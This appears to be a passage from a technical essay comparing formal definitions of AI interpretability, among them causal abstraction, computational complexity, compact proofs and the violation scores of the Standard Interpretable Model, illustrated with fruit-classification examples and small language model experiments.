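The main obstacle is that exact inference is hard in general. With n hidden yes-or-no variables, simple enumeration must add up 2ⁿ combinations. Algorithms can avoid much of this work when the network has a convenient structure. Zhang and Poole, in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, use the structure that arises when causes combine through a simple operation such as "or". For example, if any of 20 faults makes a fruit unsaleable, a full table needs 2²⁰ rows, over a million, but an algorithm can combine the faults a few at a time. On networks for medical diagnosis, their method was more efficient than earlier ones and could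 handle larger networks.

No known algorithm performs exact inference quickly on every network. Any logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns can be written as a network in which a coin toss sets each unknown and boxes check whether the results satisfy the puzzle's rules. The final box outputs 1 with a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for exact inference would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

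Belief propagation is exact on networks without loops, but its basic form gives only approximate answers on many networks with loops. Even the fruit model has a loop, because ripeness affects the output both directly and through redness.

Alignment is likely to require the most computation of the three tasks. Comparing two encoders took a few multiplications, but an encoder with only 100 yes-or-no parameters has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and real encoders can have millions of parameters. Developers would probably keep training encoders the usual way and use a different algorithm for interventions and counterfactuals.

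A continuous quantity such as sugar content usually has a probability of 0 of taking any exact value, so the simple form of Bayes' theorem would divide by 0. Cho and Jacobs explain that a version with probability densities often works, but that in general an inversion may not exist or may be impossible to compute. Barbiero and colleagues guarantee that inversions exist by using standard Borel spaces, a class that includes the real numbers. However, Jacobs, Széles and Stein caution that one of the assumptions behind their own rules for simplifying diagrams fails on Borel spaces. Di Lavore and colleagues offer a different construction that can represent exact observations of continuous values.

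A separate problem is that some sets of values have no uniform prior. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi define it for finite sets, where each of n values has probability 1/n. There is no uniform distribution over all the whole numbers, because equal probabilities would add up to either 0 or infinity instead of 1. The real line has no uniform distribution either, although Barbiero and colleagues allow a do-intervention to set a concept to any real number.

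A different prior could sometimes take its place, but replacing the concept's box with the constant k, as the 2025 paper did, is simpler and works on any space. A do-intervention then no longer involves Bayesian inversion, because a constant has no prior to update.

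## Definitions from causality, computational complexity and proof length

Barbiero and colleagues represent a model as a conditional probability table, which cannot distinguish the staircase light with two switches from the one with a single faulty switch. Other researchers have based formal definitions on properties that the table leaves out: a model's internal causal structure, the computing time needed to answer questions about it, and the length of a proof that it performs well. None of these definitions includes a user, which makes them easier to check than the symmetry conditions, but each depends on an assumption about what people can understand.

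### Causal abstraction

Knowing the arithmetic of every neuron in a network does not give researchers a simpler algorithm that describes the same process in terms people understand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when such an algorithm is faithful to the network.

The researcher first proposes an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and translates the neurons' activity into that variable's values. Neurons that match no variable go into a leftover group. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results. In symbols, τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i)) for every intervention i that the alignment covers. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's final state. Inference equivariance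 also compares two routes to an answer, but it varies only the input, while causal abstraction also varies the intermediate steps.

One example from Geiger and colleagues is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons to check each pair.

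They test the alignment with interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activity with the activity that another input, the source, would have produced. Here is one case:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | yes | no | false |
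| Source | square, triangle | triangle, triangle | no | yes | false |
| Base with the source's first check | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | no | no | true |

The algorithm predicts "true" for the last row, although the answer to both original inputs is "false". When the experimenter copies the values of the four neurons for the first check from the source run into the base run, the network also outputs "true".

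Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. There are three possible shapes, so the task has 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each check. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, so it scores 100%. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a score of 100% means that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score measures how closely it approximates the network.

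Lower scores, however, need to be compared with a baseline. Suppose another network answers all 81 inputs correctly and has neurons that record whether the first pair matches but don't affect the rest of the network. Swapping those neurons' values would never change the network's answer. The algorithm's answer would change whenever the base and source differ on whether the first pair matches, which happens in 4/9 of the combinations. The two would agree in the other 5/9, so the network would still score 56%.

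Researchers usually want to explain trained networks, whose variables may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that they could not tell from the weights of a network trained on the shapes task whether it uses the algorithm. In earlier work, some of them had found a way to learn a rotation of the network's activity (a reversible mixing of neurons into new coordinates) after which the algorithm fits. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with extending this method to large language models. Restricting the translation to a rotation matters because an arbitrarily complicated translation can make the condition trivial to satisfy.

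The score also depends on which swaps the experimenter tries, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which to use. An average over random swaps could hide a failure on a rare but dangerous kind of input. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the situation, and suggest that some inputs may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while others matter less.

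Causal abstraction defines faithfulness better than it defines interpretability. Every network is an exact abstraction of itself, with each neuron as its own variable, but this doesn't make the network any easier to understand. Causal abstraction can define interpretability only if researchers also limit how complicated the abstracted algorithm can be, and that limit depends on who has to understand it.

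### Explanations that could be false

Falsifiability is one of the conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place on mechanistic explanations. They require an explanation to be:

- **Model-level**, so that it concerns the network and not the surrounding software, such as tools and prompting strategies.
- **Ontic**, so that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
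- **Causal-mechanistic**, so that it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- **Falsifiable**, as Lee and colleagues also require of interpretability claims.

Under one definition, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer, so reproducing the network's outputs alone is not enough.

They also adopt three tests, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for whether a network's activity represents a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activity. Removing the information about the property must make the network perform worse at its task. Copying that information into a run on another input must make the network more likely to treat that input as having the property. The ignored neurons in the shapes task pass the probe test but fail the other two.

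Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that which explanation is best depends on the user, both on the concepts they start with and on what they want to do. Someone who has to guarantee a network's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly. On this view, researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without agreeing on how precise it should be.

### What a causal claim has to name

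In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state every claim about a model's internal workings in causal terms. They ask researchers to specify each claim's estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of manipulations they would need to estimate that quantity. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses they cannot tell apart using the evidence. As an analogy, they describe two iron filings, one magnetised, that a person can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

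The paper's main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. The paper sorts the questions a researcher might ask by Pearl's "causal ladder", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals.

At the level of association, the researcher asks whether activity in a given layer predicts refusal. A successful probe does not show that the layer computes the refusal, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both that activity and the refusal.

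In an intervention, the researcher replaces the activity with a chosen value and checks whether the model refuses more often. If it does, changing the activity affects refusal under the tested conditions. But the result does not show that this is the only pathway that affects refusal, or that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

A counterfactual question is about one prompt that the model did not refuse. What change in the model's activity would have made it refuse? The answer holds for that prompt, but the researcher needs a causal model to extend it to others.

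In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. For instance, some papers showed that changing a set of components affected a behaviour, then called that set "the" circuit. The estimate is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads words like "encodes".

They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specific changes to a network with no randomness, because a developer can make the change and rerun the prompt. The view is more plausible for claims about concepts. An edit meant to remove "harmful" might also alter the topic or tone, and the rerun would not show which of these changes affected the output.

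Nanda and colleagues judge interpretability work by its success on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues apply their standard to this approach and reply that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. How much a researcher has to rule out depends on the intended use. They suggest that steering a model may require finding only the right group of related concepts, while editing its knowledge requires separating the individual concepts.

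### Computational complexity

Another approach defines interpretability by how much computation it takes to explain a model's answers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, with respect to some question, if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

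For example, a linear model might give a fruit 4 points for being round, 3 for being red, 2 for having a stalk and 1 for being small, and output "apple" at 6 points or more. A fruit with all four features scores 10.

- *What is the smallest change that would alter the answer?* Removing any one feature leaves at least 6 points, but removing "round" and "red" leaves 3, so the answer is two features.
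- *What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer?* "Round" and "red" give 7 points whatever the other features are, and no single feature is enough. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason.
- *How many combinations of features give "apple"?* The answer is 7 of the 16.

A computer can quickly answer the first two questions about a linear model by ranking the features by their points. Counting is harder because the count depends on how the points combine.

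Barceló and colleagues compared linear models with neural networks and decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin. The last row of the table is about the whole model instead of a single answer, and comes from *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024).

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters this answer | fast | fast | NP-complete |
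| Smallest set of features that guarantees this answer | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations that give "yes" | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |
| Smallest set of features that settles every answer | coNP-complete | fast | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still. These rankings depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

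The results partly support the common view. Neural networks are never easier than the other two classes, and decision diagrams are easier than networks for all of these questions. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. They found that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 for the question about the smallest change, under a further unproved assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

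Other results are less intuitive. Counting is as hard for linear models as for neural networks, but only linear models allow an efficient approximation of the count. Finding the shortest reason for a single answer is harder for decision trees than for linear models. A user who follows a tree through 20 questions has a reason for its answer, but a much shorter one may exist. The number of feature sets to search for it grows exponentially.

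Bassan and colleagues found that explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one of its answers. For decision diagrams, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that settles every answer, but not the smallest set that settles a single answer. Both problems are harder for neural networks, though explaining the whole model is still easier. The whole model has only one minimal set, whereas a single answer can have exponentially many. That one set contains every feature that can change the answer on its own for at least one input, so a computer can find it by checking the features one at a time.

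Linear models, by contrast, can be easy to explain one answer at a time but hard to explain as a whole. In the fruit example, being small matters only if some combination of the other features scores exactly 5. "Red" and "has a stalk" together score 5, so "small" belongs in the set. With hundreds of features and large weights, searching for such a combination becomes a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem.

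However, an explanation that is quick to compute may not be useful. In the fruit example, the set that settles every answer contains all four features, so the user learns almost nothing from it. The classification also describes how worst-case difficulty grows across a whole class of models, so it can't be used to judge an individual model. For example, a decision tree with a million endings belongs to the same class as one with four.

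Barceló and colleagues say their work compares a formal notion of interpretability with common beliefs about a subjective one. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the questions they chose. Researchers have since applied the approach to other kinds of model, including combinations of several models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and sums of separate functions in *Additive Models Explained* (2025).

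### Proof length

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues judge an explanation of a particular network by whether it shortens a proof about that network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they proved lower bounds on accuracy, which guarantee that a network is correct on at least some proportion of inputs. A proof that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long, while an empty proof guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. If researchers understand the network, they should be able to write a short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

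Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks differed only in the random seed used for training, and averaged 99.92% accuracy. By examining one network, the researchers found that it attends much more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They then confirmed that all 151 networks work this way.

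They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its computation. Here are four of them, with the guarantees averaged over the networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
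| Use the explanation in more detail | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy reduces the number of cases to check. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network must be right on the input 60, 20, 35, 10 if it is right on a set of simpler inputs. Each simpler input has the same largest number, 60, the same last number, 10, and at most one other number from the original, which can appear more than once. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points.

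The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but using one more fact about the network doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same kind of short proof, which replaces the network's attention calculation with a simplified version. The guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplification described the network better. In the clearest case, the fit of the simplification accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. This supports the idea that a better explanation gives a better proof, but many other things also affect tightness.

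The main difficulty is noise, because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. When researchers simplify several parts of the network separately, each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof must allow for these errors reinforcing each other. In practice they mostly do not reinforce each other, but the researchers have no short explanation of why. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Large networks have many more parts, so this could be a serious obstacle to using the method on them.

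*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate causal explanations from any source. The method suits this purpose because the researcher doesn't have to choose an alignment score or a set of swaps. However, it needs a formal statement of what counts as correct, which is easy to write for a task like finding the largest of four numbers and much harder for a concept like "apple" or "harmful request".

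A short proof may also mean little to a person. Two million operations are few for a computer, but no user could follow them. Proof length measures how far an explanation compresses the work of checking a network. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* similarly compares interpretability to a model's description length, the size of the shortest program that produces the model. Compression probably helps understanding but doesn't guarantee it, since a compressed file is usually harder to read than the original.

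### Objections to the symmetry definition

Joshi and colleagues consider the symmetry approach of Barbiero and colleagues complementary to their own, but they have two objections. One is that it does not specify how a violation leads to failure in practice. A developer who learns that a model breaks one of the conditions still has to find out whether users will mispredict its answers, their corrections will backfire, or the violation will do little harm.

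Barbiero and colleagues could answer part of this from their own definitions. If the model's concepts do not match the user's, corrections will have unexpected effects, and if the user cannot reason about the model's rule, some predictions will be wrong. They have also turned their conditions into violation scores, but these measure only how far a model departs from a condition and not the consequences of the departure.

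Interchange intervention accuracy has the same weakness, since a score of 90% does not show what goes wrong in the other 10% of swaps. The bounds of Gross and colleagues do better because they limit how often the network can fail. A guarantee of 95.3% means that it is wrong on at most 4.7% of inputs.

The other objection is that a definition based on human concepts risks a "streetlight effect", named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers who look only for structure that matches human concepts may overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

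The four conditions offer some protection against this. Suppose a fruit model relies on a skin texture that packers have no word for. If the developer leaves the texture out of the concepts, the remaining concepts lack some information relevant to the output, and the model fails information invariance. If the developer includes it as an unnamed variable, the model fails concept closure. Either way, the model is correctly classed as not interpretable for the packers.

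Barbiero and colleagues could add that the user's concepts can change. Packers could learn a new word for the texture, and the same model might then pass. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which grandmasters played better after learning concepts extracted from a chess-playing system, which suggests that people can learn some of a model's concepts. But someone has to find the texture first, and a failed condition doesn't identify what is missing.

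Causal abstraction has a similar problem, because researchers usually have to propose an algorithm before they can test it, which limits them to algorithms they can think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the underlying assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

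## Measuring the conditions in trained models, and their cost in accuracy

The four symmetry conditions are a pass-or-fail test, which is little help to a developer whose model almost meets them. The Standard Interpretable Model (SIM), which Barbiero and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November, replaces this test with three violation scores. Each score is zero when a condition holds and grows as the model departs from it.

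The scores come from three premises about what a user needs:

| Premise | What the score measures | Closest earlier condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model means the same by a word as the user does | How often the model ranks objects differently from the user | Concept-closure invariance |
| The output depends only on concepts the user shares | How much of the output's sensitivity lies outside those concepts | Information invariance |
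| The user can reason about the rule that leads from concepts to output | How far the rule departs from a chosen class of functions | Structural invariance |

The right-hand column is approximate, because Barbiero and colleagues do not say how the three symmetries relate to the earlier four. Inference equivariance, the requirement that the user's answers match the model's, has no score of its own. The SIM also drops the requirement that the concepts hold much less information than the input, so none of the scores directly limits how many concepts a model uses.

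### Concept order

The earlier definition treated a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects. The SIM also covers concepts that come in degrees, such as redness, and identifies the meaning of such a concept with the order in which it puts objects. The numbers themselves don't matter. Here are a user's redness scores for three apples, and the scores from two models:

| Apple | User | Model A | Model B |
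|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pink | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Red | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Model A is closer to the user's numbers, with an average error of about 0.07 compared with 0.3 for model B. But model A ranks the pink apple above the red one, so it gets one pair in three wrong, while model B gets every pair right. By the SIM's standard, only model B's concept of "red" matches the user's. For a yes-or-no concept such as "round", the standard requires every object that is round to score higher than every object that isn't.

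Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment where they trained networks to reproduce randomly assigned concept scores. Of the three networks they compared, the one trained only to minimise average error had the lowest error and the most pairs in the wrong order. This is a good reason not to use average error to measure whether a model shares a user's concepts.

The order score has gaps too, because it ignores pairs that the user ranks equally. If a packer sees no difference between two apples, and the model rates one as paler and rejects it, the score stays at zero even though the packer could not have predicted the rejection. Barbiero and colleagues accept that understanding can be one-way. In their example, a teacher can tell two shades of grey apart and a student cannot, so the teacher can follow the student's distinctions but the student cannot follow all of the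 teacher's. With the apples, however, the model is in the teacher's position, and the packer needs to understand the model.

A group of users can also have preferences that no model could satisfy. Suppose one packer ranks three apples by ripeness as A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two packers put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. Any scores a model gives the apples will go against the majority on at least one pair.

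### Output dependence

The SIM uses gradients to measure whether the output depends only on the concepts. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's inputs changes. Suppose a model receives two numbers, z₁ for redness and z₂ for the amount of leaf in the background. It has a single concept, c = z₁, and outputs f = 3z₁ + 4z₂. The output's gradient is (3, 4) and the concept's is (1, 0).

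The score is the fraction of the squared length of the output's gradient that lies outside the concept's direction. The gradient (3, 4) has squared length 9 + 16 = 25, of which 9 lies in the concept's direction, so the score is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If the output were 3z₁, the score would be 0.

With several concepts and outputs, the formula is

1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f).

Q_c and Q_f are sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the concepts and of the outputs, respectively. The expression between the bars compares every vector in one set with every vector in the other, and the squared norm sums the squares of the results. Dividing by rank(∇f), the number of independent directions in which the outputs change, gives the average per output direction.

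A score of exactly zero has a clear meaning, but intermediate scores depend on the units. If someone recorded the amount of leaf in units a thousand times smaller, the same model would be f = 3z₁ + 0.004z₂, and its score would fall from 0.64 to less than 0.000002, even though its answers would be the same. The numbers inside a neural network have no natural units, so comparing the scores of two networks is risky.

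Even a score of zero does not guarantee that a user can work out the model's output from its concepts, because gradients describe only small changes. Suppose a model outputs an apple's size, and its only concept is how far that size is from the ideal. Any small change in size also changes the distance from the ideal, so the score is zero for every apple that is not exactly the ideal size. But a user who knows only that an apple is 1 cm from the ideal cannot tell whether the model's output is 1 cm above the ideal or 1 cm below it.

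The formula is also undefined where the output is flat, because the rank there is zero. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, since it changes only when an input crosses a threshold.

### A baseline for the dependence score

A low dependence score can also happen by chance. Suppose the model's representation has n numbers, and the concepts cover r independent directions that have nothing to do with the output. If we describe the output's direction by n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, the squares average 1/n. The concepts therefore account for about r/n of the total, so the score is about 1 − r/n.

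In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions score about 0.9 and 900 score about 0.1. With 1,000 independent directions, the score is exactly 0 for every model, because the concepts span the whole space. A score of 0.1 might therefore be impressive with 10 concepts, but with 900 it is about what random directions would score.

In the leaf example, n = 2 and r = 1, so a random direction would score 0.5 on average. The model scored 0.64, so its output is less closely tied to redness than to a typical random direction.

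Barbiero and colleagues do not report a baseline of this kind, although one would be easy to add. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly compare individual neurons with random directions. Even a comparison with random directions may be too lenient, because a network's concepts and outputs may both tend to follow the directions in which its data vary most. They could then overlap more than random directions do without being related in any useful way.

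### Function class

The remaining score measures whether the user can reason about the rule that turns concepts into an output. The developer chooses a mathematical operation that gives zero for every function the user can reason about and a nonzero result for all others. For a user who can reason only about straight lines, the operation is the second derivative, which measures how sharply a function bends. The rule 3c + 1 has a slope of 3 everywhere, so its second derivative is 0. The rule c² has a slope of 2c, so its second derivative is 2 and the rule fails the test. Other operations identify exponential, periodic or step-shaped functions.

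This works well for a rule's shape but not for its size. A weighted sum of 33,000 concepts has a second derivative of zero, just like a weighted sum of two. Barbiero and colleagues give sparse linear functions as an example of what people can reason about, but their recipe for building a suitable rule cannot produce exactly that class. The recipe forms weighted sums of a fixed set of basic functions, and the sum of two sparse functions may not be sparse. For example, if one function uses seven concepts and another uses seven different ones, their sum uses fourteen.

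Combining the function-class score with the order score also causes a problem, because a model can get a perfect zero on all three scores without satisfying inference equivariance. Suppose the model's redness score is always the cube of the user's, and the model outputs its own score unchanged. All three scores are zero because the order is right, the output depends only on redness, and the rule is a straight line on the model's scale. But the rule is a cube on the user's scale, so an apple that the user scores at 0.5 gets 0.125 from the model, and one that the user scores at 1 gets 1. A user who reasons only in straight lines would predict the wrong output for many apples, unless the model displayed its own redness scores.

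### Penalties and built-in constraints

Developers can use the scores during training, by adding them to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ₁ × order score + λ₂ × dependence score + λ₃ × function-class score.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each condition matters compared with accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues derive a training procedure by treating the model's parameters as a particle moving through a landscape whose height is this weighted total. The result is gradient descent with momentum, a standard method, but without friction, so the particle never comes to rest. This makes the derivation more useful as an analogy than as a practical training method. They trained their language models with an ordinary optimiser.

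The alternative is to build the conditions into the architecture, so that no parameter setting can violate them. A concept bottleneck enforces the condition on output dependence, and restricting the predictor to a suitable form, such as a weighted sum, enforces the condition on the function class.

Concept order is the hardest to build in, because nobody has access to the user's ranking of all possible objects. In one design, developers start with examples that people have ranked, and give each example the score of the one below it plus a positive amount. Three ranked apples might get scores of 1.3, 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 and 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. A new apple gets an average of these scores, weighted by how similar it is to each example. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its score is 1.97.

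This ensures that the ranked examples' scores are in the right order, but a new apple's score depends on what the network treats as similar. If the network treats photographs with the same amount of leaf as similar, the redness score will partly depend on the amount of leaf.

The November version of the paper includes a proof for another design, in which the concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The weights must make the score rise by exactly 1 for each ranked pair in the training data. No weights can do this for all three pairs of three ranked apples. If the pink apple scores 1 more than the pale one, and the red apple scores 1 more than the pink one, the red apple scores 2 more than the pale one instead of the required 1. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the pairs are independent of each other. Developers could avoid the contradiction by using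 only neighbouring pairs, since the rest of the order follows from those.

Barbiero and colleagues compared penalties with built-in constraints on small artificial problems. For concept order, the penalty reduced the number of reversed pairs, and the built-in constraint reduced it further. For output dependence, they trained networks on four points and applied the penalty at one location. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the penalised network did about as well as the bottleneck network at that location, but elsewhere its output still depended on things other than the concept.

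The experiment illustrates a general weakness of penalties, which discourage violations only where developers apply them. A model can therefore respond to interventions as expected on the training data and differently on new inputs. Penalising a single location was bound to give a local result, and a penalty applied at thousands of points would presumably do much better, but a bottleneck guarantees the dependence everywhere.

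Penalties have the advantage of being adjustable. When Barbiero and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data and raised λ₃ from 0.00001 to 10, the curve gradually straightened. Developers can also apply a penalty to a finished model, which matters if retraining from scratch would be too expensive.

### Scores for large models

Barbiero and colleagues also applied their conditions to models that other developers had built. In one test, they checked whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, ordered images correctly by redness, and found that the order could be wrong. They corrected the order without retraining the models, by scoring each image on its similarity to prototypes whose order they already knew.

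Redness is a convenient concept for such a test because the correct order can be computed from the pixels. A concept such as "ripe" or "harmful" would need human rankings, and people would disagree about some of them. The repair helps a user predict the model only if the rest of the model uses the repaired score. Otherwise it adds a better measure of redness but leaves the model working as before.

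Another test used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and many people read this reasoning as an explanation of the answer. Barbiero and colleagues treated the written reasoning as the model's concepts and measured how much the answer depended on it. The violation score was above 0.8, so most of the answer's sensitivity lay outside the directions associated with the reasoning.

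This is good evidence that not everything passes through the written reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning has little influence, because the baseline is missing. Random directions would also score above 0.8 if they covered less than a fifth of the representation's dimensions.

The most encouraging result is for Steerling-8B, the language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts. Its plotted dependence score fell below 0.1 with only about 500 of those concepts. A reference curve in the same experiment implies that the plotted values are square roots of the score defined above, in which case a plotted value of 0.1 corresponds to a score of 0.01.

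Here the baseline supports Barbiero and colleagues. A set of 500 random directions would score 0.01 only if the representation had about 505 dimensions. Language models of this size usually have about 4,000, which would give a random score of about 0.88. But with all 33,000 concepts, the score would almost certainly be zero whatever the model had learned, because that many directions would cover all 4,000 dimensions.

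If the experimenters choose the 500 concepts that affect an output most, they should compare them with random directions chosen in the same way. The test also leaves out the model's unlabelled concepts, which contribute to ordinary outputs too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* divides the model's internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model learned on its own, and a residual for whatever remains. A user who wants to know how much of an answer comes from labelled concepts needs a test that includes all three parts.

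### Accuracy in small language models

To measure how the conditions affect accuracy, Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. All five had the same basic network, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Four of them also had 623 labelled concepts. One of these four predicted the next token from the concepts alone, and the other three added a residual in different ways.

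They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They also changed the concepts' values and measured the average effect on the model's predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.2 million | Lowest | Has no concepts |
| Concepts only | 4.9 million | More than ten times the opaque model's | Used here as the standard |
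| Unrestricted residual | 9.8 million | Higher than with the isolated residual | About a third of the standard |
| Isolated residual | 6.0 million | Lowest of the four with concepts | About two-thirds of the standard |
| Steerling's design | 6.1 million | Higher than with the isolated residual | Smallest of the four |

Using concepts alone made the model's predictions much worse. A tenfold increase in perplexity means that the model is missing about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10) about each token. This is not surprising for stories, since knowing that a sentence is about an animal and has a sad tone, for instance, doesn't help much in deciding whether the next word is "the" or "a".

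An unrestricted residual recovers accuracy but weakens the user's control. The residual can carry the same information as the concepts, so changing a concept has less effect.

To prevent this, Barbiero and colleagues propose an isolated residual, which cannot affect the part of the model that predicts from concepts. They also add a consistency penalty during training, so that changing a concept affects the full prediction the same way it affects the concept-based one. In their tests, changing a concept had the same average effect with the residual on or off.

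They also checked whether users could steer the text. When they set a group of related concepts to 1 instead of 0, the probability of the group's associated tokens more than doubled in both the concept-only model and the model with the isolated residual. The increase was smaller with the unrestricted residual. Steerling's design showed the largest difference between the two settings, because suppressing a group brought the probability of its tokens close to zero.

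The comparison with Steerling's design is less direct than the others, because the experimenters intervened on it by adding concepts to the network's early layers instead of changing concept values near the end. That may help explain why the average effect was so small. Steerling's design also trains the residual to avoid carrying information about the concepts, which Barbiero and colleagues think reduces the residual's capacity and so lowers accuracy.

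All four models with concepts, including those with a residual, predicted the labels accurately. This accuracy is the probability that an example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so it tests the order of the scores, as the SIM recommends.

The dependence score would have been of little use here because the network's internal state has only 128 dimensions for each token, and 623 concepts could easily cover them all. Any prediction computed from that state would then score zero, even one that bypassed the concepts. Changing the concepts and observing the result is a more informative test.

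### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. They write in the abstract that language models based on the SIM match equivalent opaque models without compromising on interpretability. In the results they report, however, the model with the isolated residual closes most but not all of the gap. It also has about 43% more parameters than the opaque model, so part of its accuracy may come from its size.

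A more serious problem is that the model's full output no longer depends on the concepts alone. Barbiero and colleagues count the model as meeting the dependence condition, which is true of its concept-based part, but the user reads tokens from the full model. Switching off the residual returns perplexity to about the level of the concept-only model, so the residual supplies most of the information missing from the concepts.

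A concept-based model can match any opaque model's accuracy if a residual is allowed. If the residual is defined as the difference between the two models' scores for each possible answer, adding it to the concept-based scores reproduces the opaque model exactly. The concept-based part still meets every condition, and changing a concept while the residual stays fixed still changes the total, but the concepts might explain almost nothing about the answers. We therefore need to know how much of the prediction comes through the concepts. In the small language models, the concepts seem to provide less than half of what matters for accuracy but keep most of the control that the concept-only model offered.

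This may still be valuable. A user could steer a story towards animals without being able to explain every word of it. But someone who has to justify a medical decision may need to know that nothing outside the listed concepts affected it, and a model with a residual can't assure them of that.

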